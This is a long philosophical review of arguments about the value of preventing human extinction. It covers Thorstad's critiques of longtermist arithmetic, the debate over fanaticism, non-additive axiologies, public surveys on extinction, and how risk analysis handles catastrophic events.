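Thorstad's paper leaves out the argument that probably matters most to today's longtermists, which is that AI will end the time of perils. He sets it aside in a footnote as too large a question for the paper. Carl Shulman's list of reasons to expect lasting safety, part of which appears in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, includes aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI and automated policing that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. According to Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, this argument requires that misaligned AI is a serious risk now, that aligned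 AI could remove the other risks, and that the resulting future would be good by the standards of something like total utilitarianism. Because each premise is controversial, the organisation suggests giving their combination a low probability.

Some risks might also disappear because people face them only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall's reply to Thorstad, distinguishes "state risks", which continue for as long as people are exposed to them, from "transition risks". Nuclear war is a state risk. The invention of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk. If humanity survives it, or if such an AI turns out to be impossible, that danger is over. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, which he calls a subjective judgement.

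He also points out that nobody knows the rate of extinction. At 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the chance is about 18%. This uncertainty greatly lengthens the expected future, but it doesn't by itself overturn Thorstad's result. If the rate is constant, removing this century's risk gains *v* whatever the rate is. A longtermist needs some chance that the risk is high today and low later, and transition risks are a better reason to believe that.

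### Is a small chance enough?

Thorstad had called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. In "Rule high stakes in, not out", the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely, because a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. To rule out high stakes, he argues, a critic would have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely. Thorstad quotes this reply at length in his answer, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025).

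In the worked example, someone who gives the time of perils a 1% probability and constant risk the other 99% should value removing this century's risk at about 18*v*, which is much more than *v* but not astronomical. If later risk falls to one in a million per century, the value is about 1,668*v*, and growth could raise it much further. Thorstad has conceded that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would restore an astronomical value.

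Thorstad objects that people assign such probabilities too easily. The versions that yield the largest values combine several claims: risk is 10–20% this century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He argues that no one is entitled to give this combination a starting probability of 1%. People can invent endless scenarios with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of these scenarios must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

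In a comment beneath the essay, Yetter-Chappell replied that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. He said he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade people who consider the hypothesis negligibly likely.

Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, and a verdict of "inconclusive" was too weak to support Thorstad's conclusion. But Yetter-Chappell's reply doesn't establish how likely humanity is to become safe. The case for preventing extinction then depends much more on that probability than on how many people the galaxy could hold, and neither side has a good way to estimate it.

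### Other charges against the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists confuse cumulative risk with risk per period, ignore background risk and neglect how populations change.

The first criticism concerns Bostrom's Earth-only calculation of the value of cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. He assumes that avoiding catastrophe gives humanity a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. Pessimists put the current risk about 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's "small" cut in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century, much of it in centuries that people today can't control.

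Thorstad shows the effect of background risk by reworking a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, humanity would last a million years with 10 billion people alive at a time. But people who survive a pandemic could still die in a nuclear war or an AI takeover. The table shows the lowest cost under each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk, followed by Thorstad's corrections for a total extinction risk of 20% per century.

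| Highest estimate of biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Corrected, if spending lowers biological risk in every century | Corrected, if spending lowers it only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 14 in 100,000 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 8 in 100,000 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. The original estimates are all cheaper than that, but none of those in the last column are. This is an argument against the claim that biosecurity is vastly better than malaria nets. Biosecurity may still be worth funding, since some of the corrected costs would still look reasonable to a government that values a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

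The third charge is that longtermists assume future populations will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, and Thorstad notes that standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will drop well below a billion. But low fertility might not last for thousands of years, since groups that have more children would become a larger share of the population. Digital minds wouldn't depend on birth rates, so this charge is strongest against estimates that leave them out.

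The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies to all three in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Even a civilisation bound to destroy itself after 10,000 years might first create immense value, for example by running vast numbers of happy digital minds. A model can cancel such large stakes only if the probability of a future falls as fast as its value rises. Anyone with some doubt about such a model should give some weight to futures whose probability falls more slowly than their value rises, and those futures will dominate the calculation.

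If the first two charges are right, longtermists can still say that the far future matters most, but they must estimate the risk in later centuries before they can value a reduction in today's risk. They could no longer multiply by 10¹⁶ on the grounds that it is conservative. Bentham's Bulldog avoids this by relying on unlikely but extraordinarily large futures, which raises another problem.

### How quickly does our influence fade?

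Extinction from another cause is only one way an action taken today could lose its effect. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks more generally whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks. He gives several reasons for pessimism. Experts' political and economic forecasts are often poor and get worse over longer periods. Small changes in complex systems can have large, unpredictable effects. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly foresaw the results of their choices centuries ahead.

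Tarsney studies actions meant to make a persistent difference, such as keeping civilisation in existence or establishing a better constitution. Such an action has a large expected value only if four conditions hold: one state of the world is much better than the alternative, people can make the better state more likely, that state would last once it exists, and the alternative would last too. For example, if a country would have become democratic ten years later anyway, a successful campaign today gains only ten extra years of democracy.

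He uses two models of the future. In one, humanity settles the stars and the value of civilisation eventually grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In a simplified version, let *s* be the annual chance that some event wipes out the difference an action has made. If every year has the same value, the total benefit is proportional to 1/*s*, so when *s* is one in 1,000, the action gains about a thousand years' worth. If value grows with the cube of time, the total is proportional to 6/*s*⁴, so making *s* ten times smaller multiplies the benefit by 10,000.

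Nobody knows *s*, and this uncertainty matters far more if humanity expands through space than if it remains on a steady Earth. Suppose *s* is almost certainly one in 1,000, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is only one in a million. On a steady Earth, the unlikely case adds about a tenth of a percent to the expected benefit, which is negligible. If humanity expands through space, the unlikely case contributes a million times as much as the likely one.

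This helps explain Tarsney's mixed verdict. He chose empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism and still found its case robust for people who simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the result depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. If he is right, our inability to predict the far future doesn't refute longtermism, but on those views it does make longtermism a bet on a very unlikely payoff.

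### Tiny probabilities

Philosophers call a willingness to accept such bets "fanaticism". In the standard example, known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You don't believe him, so he promises a bigger one. If your doubt doesn't grow as fast as his promises, handing over the wallet will eventually have a higher expected value than keeping it.

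Longtermist arguments can take the same form. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who suggests there may be a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future in which the number of happy minds doubles with each fixed addition of energy. The blogger adds that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. The method then gives the same answer whatever the evidence, including the probability of an asteroid impact, the price of malaria nets and all of Thorstad's corrections, which makes it a poor basis for an academic field.

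One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but proposed thresholds vary enormously. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 in 10¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is above Borel's threshold. But if the astronomical payoff also requires a time of perils, and that has a 1% probability, the combined chance is one in ten million, which is below Borel's threshold. Both figures are far above Monton's.

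Thorstad's strategy of "shedding zeroes" has most force here. Each time longtermists answer an objection by saying that it might be wrong, they have to multiply their estimate by the chance that the objection is wrong. An estimate with forty spare zeroes can stay large after many such multiplications, but the probability that the whole argument is right keeps shrinking. Anyone who refuses to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do will eventually reject the argument.

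Any threshold creates problems of its own, however. Suppose someone can save a thousand lives for certain, and you offer her a 99% chance of saving a million instead. She should surely accept. You then offer a slightly lower chance of saving a thousand times more, and so on. Each exchange looks good, but after about 2,300 of them she has less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving anybody. To avoid this, she has to refuse at some point, giving up an enormously larger benefit to keep a slightly higher chance of success. Under a threshold, every donor's contribution can also count as worthless even when the donors together have a good chance of success.

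A different remedy is to put an upper limit on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives in a free, peaceful and unspoilt world. Most of us would not swap that for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however much better. If value has a limit, some gambles are not worth taking, however large the promised benefit. But then 10⁵² lives may be hardly better than 10¹⁵, in which case the largest estimates of future lives would add little to the argument for longtermism.

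How serious this problem is depends on who is choosing. A government or a large foundation may have a fair chance of affecting whether humanity survives this century, and can act on that chance without being fanatical. A small donor, or anyone whose argument depends on the largest imaginable futures, is much closer to the victim of Pascal's mugging, who hands over a wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

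### Are surviving futures all alike?

Forethought objects to Maxipok from within longtermism by disputing Dichotomy, the premise that futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures span a wide and continuous range.

*Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of an action into two parts. If *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, the gain is:

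(*P*new − *P*old) × *K*old + *P*new × (*K*new − *K*old)

The first part is the "existential impact" and the second is the "trajectory impact". The world government that prevents bioterrorism but makes the future worse has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, but only the existential impact counts under Maxipok.

Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually converge on the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid learning it so that his goals never change. A more elaborate defence is that people soon run out of selfish uses for their money, so if everyone becomes fantastically rich, even a weak desire to do good might determine how most of the universe's resources are used. But some selfish desires have no such limit (two people can both want to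 be the richest person alive), and people with sincere moral goals can have the wrong ones, such as using a galaxy's resources to build temples.

Another defence of Maxipok is that value has an upper limit. If common-sense utopia is already nearly perfect, then most futures in which humanity does reasonably well will be nearly perfect too. This would support Maxipok and remove the problem of fanaticism, but only by giving up the astronomical numbers that made the far future seem so important. The paper also considers the idea that the best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all others, which would make most surviving futures close to worthless by comparison. It finds none of these defences adequate. Different groups might divide the future's resources, with some using their share well and others badly, putting the total value somewhere in the middle.

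The best remaining argument for Maxipok is the washing-out hypothesis, under which the effects of a better law or a fairer constitution may disappear within decades. Forethought answers that this century could fix values, institutions and the distribution of power for a very long time, particularly if people hand control to artificial general intelligence. It suggests making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and setting rules to prevent one company or country from dominating advanced AI.

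If Forethought is right, concern for the far future can still justify the field, but preventing catastrophe is no longer its obvious purpose. A longtermist institute might have as much reason to study constitutions or the legal status of digital minds as engineered viruses. It would also have to judge which surviving societies are better, which is far more contentious than whether survival is better than extinction.

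### How much longtermism does this leave?

In the minimal longtermism that Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology, because of the effects on the far future. "Expansive longtermism" goes further in three ways:

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
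|---|---|---|
| What improves the far future | Perhaps only work aimed at reducing technological risks | A wide variety of actions |
| Which decisions it affects | Some grants, careers and regulations | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| How much spending it could justify | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Perhaps more than 50% of world GDP |

The gap between the minimal and expansive views matters because many people's unease about longtermism is about the expansive one. Someone can accept the minimal view without considering the far future in everyday decisions. The minimal view also wouldn't justify making the present generation much poorer, because the most effective precautions might be fairly cheap, and further spending might then do less good than helping people now.

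Greaves and Tarsney see some ways to go beyond the minimum. Better education might produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and better forecasting might reveal dangers earlier. They are less convinced by Aschenbrenner's suggestion that faster economic growth would shorten the time of perils, because it could also hasten dangerous AI before anyone was ready for it. Apart from preventing extinction and similar catastrophes, most proposals for improving the far future rely on long, speculative chains of cause and effect. This is also the main difficulty with Forethought's alternatives. It is hard to know whether even a sensible-sounding proposal, such as a treaty that expires unless governments renew it, would make the world better in a thousand years.

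If only the minimal view is right, "longtermism" may be a misleading name for what its supporters have shown. Greaves and Tarsney point out that if work on technological risks is the only reliable way to improve the far future, it is just as true, and more informative, to say that those risks are what matter. Calling all efforts to improve the far future "longtermist" could lead donors to fund hopeless attempts to steer it, because those attempts would share a label with work on pandemics and AI. The far future would still be the reason to care about these risks, but it would do little to help researchers decide what else to study.

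## How bad is extinction on other ethical views, and what does the public think?

Many people think human extinction would be a tragedy and that society should do more to prevent it, but they agree less about why, as Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. The astronomical totals in longtermist arguments depend on treating it as a loss when happy lives never begin. Several philosophers reject that premise, or don't rely on it, and still have reasons to oppose extinction.

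Two imaginary extinctions help show how widely each reason applies. In the first, everyone dies painlessly in their sleep tonight. In the second, everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last generation live out their lives contentedly.

### The people who are alive

On a simple person-affecting view, if everyone died in their sleep, they would still lose an enormous amount, about 40 years of life each by Bostrom's estimate. If humanity died out because people had no more children, nobody would lose anything, unless the last people were lonely or had nobody to nurse them. If only deaths count, extinction is the worst possible disaster, but it differs from smaller disasters only in the number of deaths.

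Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar view by a different argument in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would make existing people suffer or die, and it would cause psychological trauma. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two, because an objection has to be made on behalf of some person, and someone who never exists has no complaint.

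On her account, the first ending is wrong because people who had no say in it would die. The childless ending is wrong only if it causes distress. Scanlon also compares objections one person at a time instead of adding them up, so contractualists like him never reach an astronomical total.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns assumes too much about people who might never exist. In a later paper, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that coming into existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing. Most of us already think this way about harm, since we think creating a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it. Many of us are also grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped avert nuclear war. If that war had happened, many people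 now alive would never have been born, so averting it can't have made them better off than they would otherwise have been. Their gratitude makes more sense if existing is good for them.

But Kaczmarek and Beard concede that it is far more controversial to say these benefits create duties. I might be lucky that my parents had me even if they had no duty to have me.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) doubts that the date of extinction matters from an impersonal point of view. He thinks people can reasonably want successors, but for local and personal reasons.

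### Humanity and its unfinished business

Anyone who finds the childless ending troubling needs a reason beyond harm to the living. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the idea that humanity has "final value", meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake, as great works of art are. On this view, there is a reason to prevent both endings even if nobody suffers, because both would destroy humanity.

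Final value need not grow in proportion to the number of people. Frick imagines a world in which each generation vanishes without a trace before the next is born. The species survives, but there is no history or tradition, and parents never know their children. This world lacks much of what seems valuable about humanity, however many people live in it.

It is harder to say how much this value should weigh against other things. Someone who treasures a language wants people to keep speaking it, but she needn't think that ten times as many speakers would make it ten times as valuable, or that saving it would justify letting people die. Humanity is presumably worth more than any language, but the idea of final value doesn't imply that humanity's survival outweighs everything else.

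Owen Clifton, a philosopher with a doctorate from Queen's University, gives another reason to look beyond the sum of happiness. Losing the future seems terrible if it would have been a utopia, but not if it would have been a dystopia. Yet a dystopia with vastly more people could contain more happiness on balance than a utopia, and a total utilitarian would then have to prefer the dystopia.

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks how knowing that extinction is coming would affect people who live before it. Suppose you know that you will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks many of your projects would lose their point. You would have little reason to start work on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop, and he suspects that even art and scholarship would seem less worthwhile. He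 expects a similar effect if everyone became infertile, even though nobody would die early.

If he is right, the childless ending may be bad for the people who choose it, because much of what they care about depends on there being later people. This reason would be weaker if they could live contentedly without successors. It may also be weaker when extinction is far in the future. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because hardly anyone else worries about an ending billions of years away. Scheffler also thinks people care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and that concern may extend further into the future, but his argument about projects applies most strongly to the next few centuries.

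Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong the earlier people who made great sacrifices for posterity. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and loses ten years of his life as a result. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. If Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting his gift, a generation that lets humanity end may wrong its ancestors in the same way.

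Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption that creating people benefits them. She also compares our ancestors to someone who gives the neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund. If the neighbours buy a new kitchen instead, she says, they haven't betrayed anyone's trust, because they never agreed to anything.

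In their reply, Kaczmarek and Beard say the neighbours did have a reason to start the fund, but that giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask. The strength of such a duty depends on how much more worthwhile people can make the original sacrifice, how much they would have to give up, and how well the burden fits with what they are inclined to do anyway. They add that no one's sacrifice can oblige others to make a greater one. This duty could plausibly require us to pay for protection against pandemics, but it couldn't require us to impoverish ourselves for the sake of 10⁵² descendants.

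So researchers don't need total utilitarianism to explain why extinction is worth preventing. But these other views give no reason to value a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk above the lives of everyone now alive. Researchers who rely on them have to show that a threat is reasonably likely or that the precautions are cheap.

### What if value doesn't simply add up?

Someone can believe that adding happy people makes the world better without believing that a world's value is the sum of the value of its lives. Philosophers call theories that use this sum "additive". Average utilitarianism, for example, is non-additive because it ranks outcomes by average well-being.

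Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, illustrate the difference between total and average utilitarianism with 10 billion people who each have a well-being of 1. We can either raise everyone to 2 or create new people with a well-being of 1.5. A total utilitarian will prefer the second option if there are enough new people. An average utilitarian will always prefer the first, because it raises the average to 2, while the second leaves it below 1.5.

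That changes if the world also contains many people and animals whom the choice doesn't affect. Tarsney and Thomas call them the background population. Suppose there are *N* of them, with an average well-being of *c*, and we add *n* people with an average of *w*. The overall average rises by:

*n*(*w* − *c*)/(*N* + *n*)

If *N* is much larger than *n*, this is very close to *n*(*w* − *c*)/*N*. Doubling the number of new people then doubles the gain, just as it would for a total utilitarian. In effect, the average utilitarian adds up how far each new life is above *c*. This is an additive theory called critical-level utilitarianism, with *c* as the critical level.

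The background population is large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 10¹¹ × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10⁷, or 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Both figures exceed the 10¹⁷ people who might live on Earth over the next billion years.

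The table adds a background population of 10¹⁷ animals, with an average well-being of zero, to the example above. It shows how many times better it is to create the new people than to double the well-being of everyone alive.

| New people | Total utilitarianism | Average utilitarianism, no background | Average utilitarianism, with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 150 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 10¹⁷ | 15 million | 0.5 | 7.5 million |
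| 10⁵² | 1.5 × 10⁴² | 0.5 | 15 million |

An average utilitarian who takes past animals into account therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction. But the advantage never reaches Bostrom's largest numbers. It levels off at 15 million, because the average can hardly rise any further once the new people far outnumber the background population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the mammals count for only about 10¹³ if we give animals less weight for their smaller brains and shorter lives, which lowers the limit in this example to about 1,500.

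A much larger background would raise the limit. Nobody knows whether other civilisations exist, but if they are common, nearly all of them are in the background, because the universe is at least 100 times larger than the part humanity could ever reach.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories. "Variable value" views, on which each extra life adds less than the one before, also come to resemble critical-level utilitarianism. Several egalitarian theories come to resemble prioritarianism, an additive view that gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. An earlier version of the paper (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) describes an exception, a theory that gives steadily less weight to people who rank higher in well-being. Under this theory, a large background population makes tiny benefits to the worst off outweigh astronomical benefits to people who are slightly better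 off.

These results help longtermists by showing that their argument from numbers doesn't strictly require an additive theory. Whether preventing extinction is good still depends on *c*, the average well-being of the background. If the background consists mostly of small animals that die young, *c* is probably close to zero or slightly negative, and ordinary human lives will raise the average. If it consists mostly of aliens with much better lives than ours, a future population of billions of happy humans would lower the average and make the world worse.

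An average utilitarian may find it absurd that her view of human extinction depends on dead mammals and unseen aliens. She could decide to count only those her choices might affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that she would then sometimes have to make the world as a whole worse, and that two people with the same theory could work against each other just because they live at different times. She could also take the absurdity as a reason to give up average utilitarianism.

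The results don't affect the views in the first half of this section either. Finneron-Burns asks whether extinction would wrong particular people, as do Kaczmarek and Beard, and a large background population doesn't give anyone a new complaint. The results also don't answer Thorstad, who already grants total utilitarianism and still calculates much smaller gains.

### What the public says

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. (Parfit's figure was 99%, but the researchers used 80% to make recovery more plausible.) The researchers then asked those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first two or the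 last two. In the basic version, only 23% of this group chose the last two, which the researchers took to mean that these participants found extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw altered versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the fourth, survivors would eventually have a very long future without war, crime or depression. Schubert and colleagues then repeated the study with 855 Americans, and tested two of the versions on 196 Oxford students and on 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

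| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would come later. The reminder more than doubled the British figure, and people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. If so, the public has barely considered the longtermist valuation and so hasn't rejected it. The result for sterility is weaker evidence, since the increase among Americans narrowly missed statistical significance.

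However, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after being told in the reminder exactly which consideration to think about. These percentages also exclude anyone who didn't rank the outcomes as expected. Counting everyone, 39% of the 248 British participants who saw the reminder called extinction uniquely bad.

The 77% figure also supports longtermism less than it appears to. That version described a nearly perfect future and said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who agreed with Frick about the value of humanity could easily give the same answer as a total utilitarian. Participants could also give this answer without believing that the stakes are astronomical. With 8 billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. A participant only has to think that losing the future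 is worse than 4.8 billion deaths to find the second difference greater. Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is about two million times larger than that.

In a separate survey, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, a premise of total utilitarianism. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 4.45, just above the midpoint. By contrast, 78% said that extinction would be bad, so many people evidently oppose it without being sure that extra happy lives improve the world.

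*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five surveys conducted in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024. Of 185 Americans who considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

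They ranked it low even though they didn't think extinction was very unlikely. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made the scale of extinction more obvious and cut the median probability they required from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority relative to other issues. In the second, some of the 568 participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The training changed neither the required probability nor their priorities.

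The training taught people to multiply but included no estimate of how many future people might exist, so we can't conclude that they understand the longtermist argument and reject it. If they counted only people alive today, a 5% chance of extinction would mean 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year over a century. Better health care might save as many lives, so someone could apply the lesson correctly and still put health care first.

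Coleman and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Both experiments used the same scale, from −3 (strongly favouring a current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention), but the untreated group averaged +0.54 in the first and −0.68 in the second. Differences in the samples or in the earlier questions apparently affected answers more than either attempt at persuasion did.

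Participants' reasons for thinking extinction bad are more informative. The strongest were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first is close to Frick's view and the third is person-affecting. The second could support longtermism, or it could mean only that we should look after whoever comes next. Nothing in the surveys suggests that most people think the far future outweighs everything else, though nobody has tested what they would say after hearing the full argument and the objections to it.

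People may still want the world to do a great deal to prevent extinction. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' first survey thought the world was spending 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%. These answers are rough, and people rarely have to say what they would give up. But 11% is several times the share that Greaves and Tarsney think minimal longtermism might justify.

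## Can extinction be analysed like any other risk, only larger?

Governments often spend money to prevent disasters that may never happen, such as dam failures and reactor meltdowns, and they have standard methods for deciding how much. In the risk-analysis framing, the same methods apply to extinction, with larger numbers. Extinction is a limiting case because the share of people killed is at its maximum. Analysts would count the deaths, value them, and estimate the probability as they do for other rare events, although only the counting would be easy.

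### Three questions and a curve

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) write that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst lists scenarios and gives each one a probability and a measure of damage. Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites their paper when explaining how analysts quantify risk.

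Suppose a river has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a flood that kills one person, a 1 in 100 chance of a flood that kills 10, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that kills 100. To draw a risk curve, the analyst starts with the probability of the worst flood and adds the probability of each smaller one in turn. The chance of at least 100 deaths is 0.001, the chance of at least 10 is 0.011, and the chance of at least one is 0.111. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US report on nuclear power, made such curves famous.

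Many analysts instead use a single number, the expected loss, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives as a common definition of risk. Each of the three floods has an expected loss of 0.1 deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the expected loss misleading, because a frequent small accident and a rare terrible one are "clearly not the same thing at all". They wanted decision-makers to see the whole curve.

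### The end of the curve

If damage is measured in deaths, the curve ends at extinction, where everyone alive dies. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, begins with a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean in 2004. If such a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, the average is 2,500 deaths a year. Posner thought that warning systems would be worth their annual cost, but that moving people away from most coasts would not.

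The same arithmetic works for any death toll. The table adds two asteroid impacts from Parson's review of Posner's book, using Posner's world population figure of six billion.

| Event | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tsunami | 1 in 100 | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| Two-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 250,000 | 1.5 billion | 6,000 |
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 100 million | 6 billion | 60 |

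Extinction is the worst outcome here but contributes the least to expected deaths. Parson suggests that moderate catastrophes may also matter most for climate change and bioterrorism. An analyst who counts only deaths therefore has no general reason to put extinction first.

A longtermist would also count the future lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth raises the expected loss from the ten-kilometre asteroid from 60 lives a year to 100 million. The two calculations use the same scenario and probability and differ only in which lives are included.

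### Probabilities without a record

Agencies can estimate the risk of car crashes by counting past ones. There are no past human extinctions to count, and nobody would be left to learn from one. Bostrom argued in 2002 that existential risks needed a different approach for this reason.

Kaplan and Garrick had already explained how to use probability without such a record. They use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. If a basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you should have of drawing number 632 or lower. You could be equally confident that a certain horse will win tomorrow's race, even though that race happens only once. In their view, people with too little data have no alternative to probability.

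This makes it meaningful to estimate the risk of extinction, but the estimates can still be poor. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by tracking them and studying craters on the Earth and Moon. The evidence about particle accelerators is less direct. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a particle that would turn the Earth into a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Two teams also calculated the highest plausible risk from the fact that cosmic rays had struck the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. The European team's limit was 1 in 500 million per year. The Brookhaven team's limits ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions.

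For engineered pandemics and AI, researchers have no physical evidence comparable to asteroid orbits or the Moon's long history, so they rely heavily on expert judgement. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, warn that people easily dismiss a risk as speculative when it has no precedent. People could do this no matter how high the risk actually was.

A list of scenarios may also leave out the one that happens. Garrick later singled out incompleteness as the most important criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He and Kaplan dealt with it by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability, using as evidence that nothing in the category had happened yet. In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly gives unforeseen dangers from human activity a 1 in 30 chance of causing existential catastrophe this century. But our survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from technologies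 that have existed for only a few years, or don't exist yet.

Reactor engineers began with very few accidents to study, but they could revise their models after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Researchers who study extinction risk can learn from near misses and smaller disasters, but they can never check their estimates against a record of human extinctions. This is a serious weakness for both framings, because longtermists need the same probability before they can multiply it by an estimate of future lives, such as 10¹⁶.

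### Posner's sums

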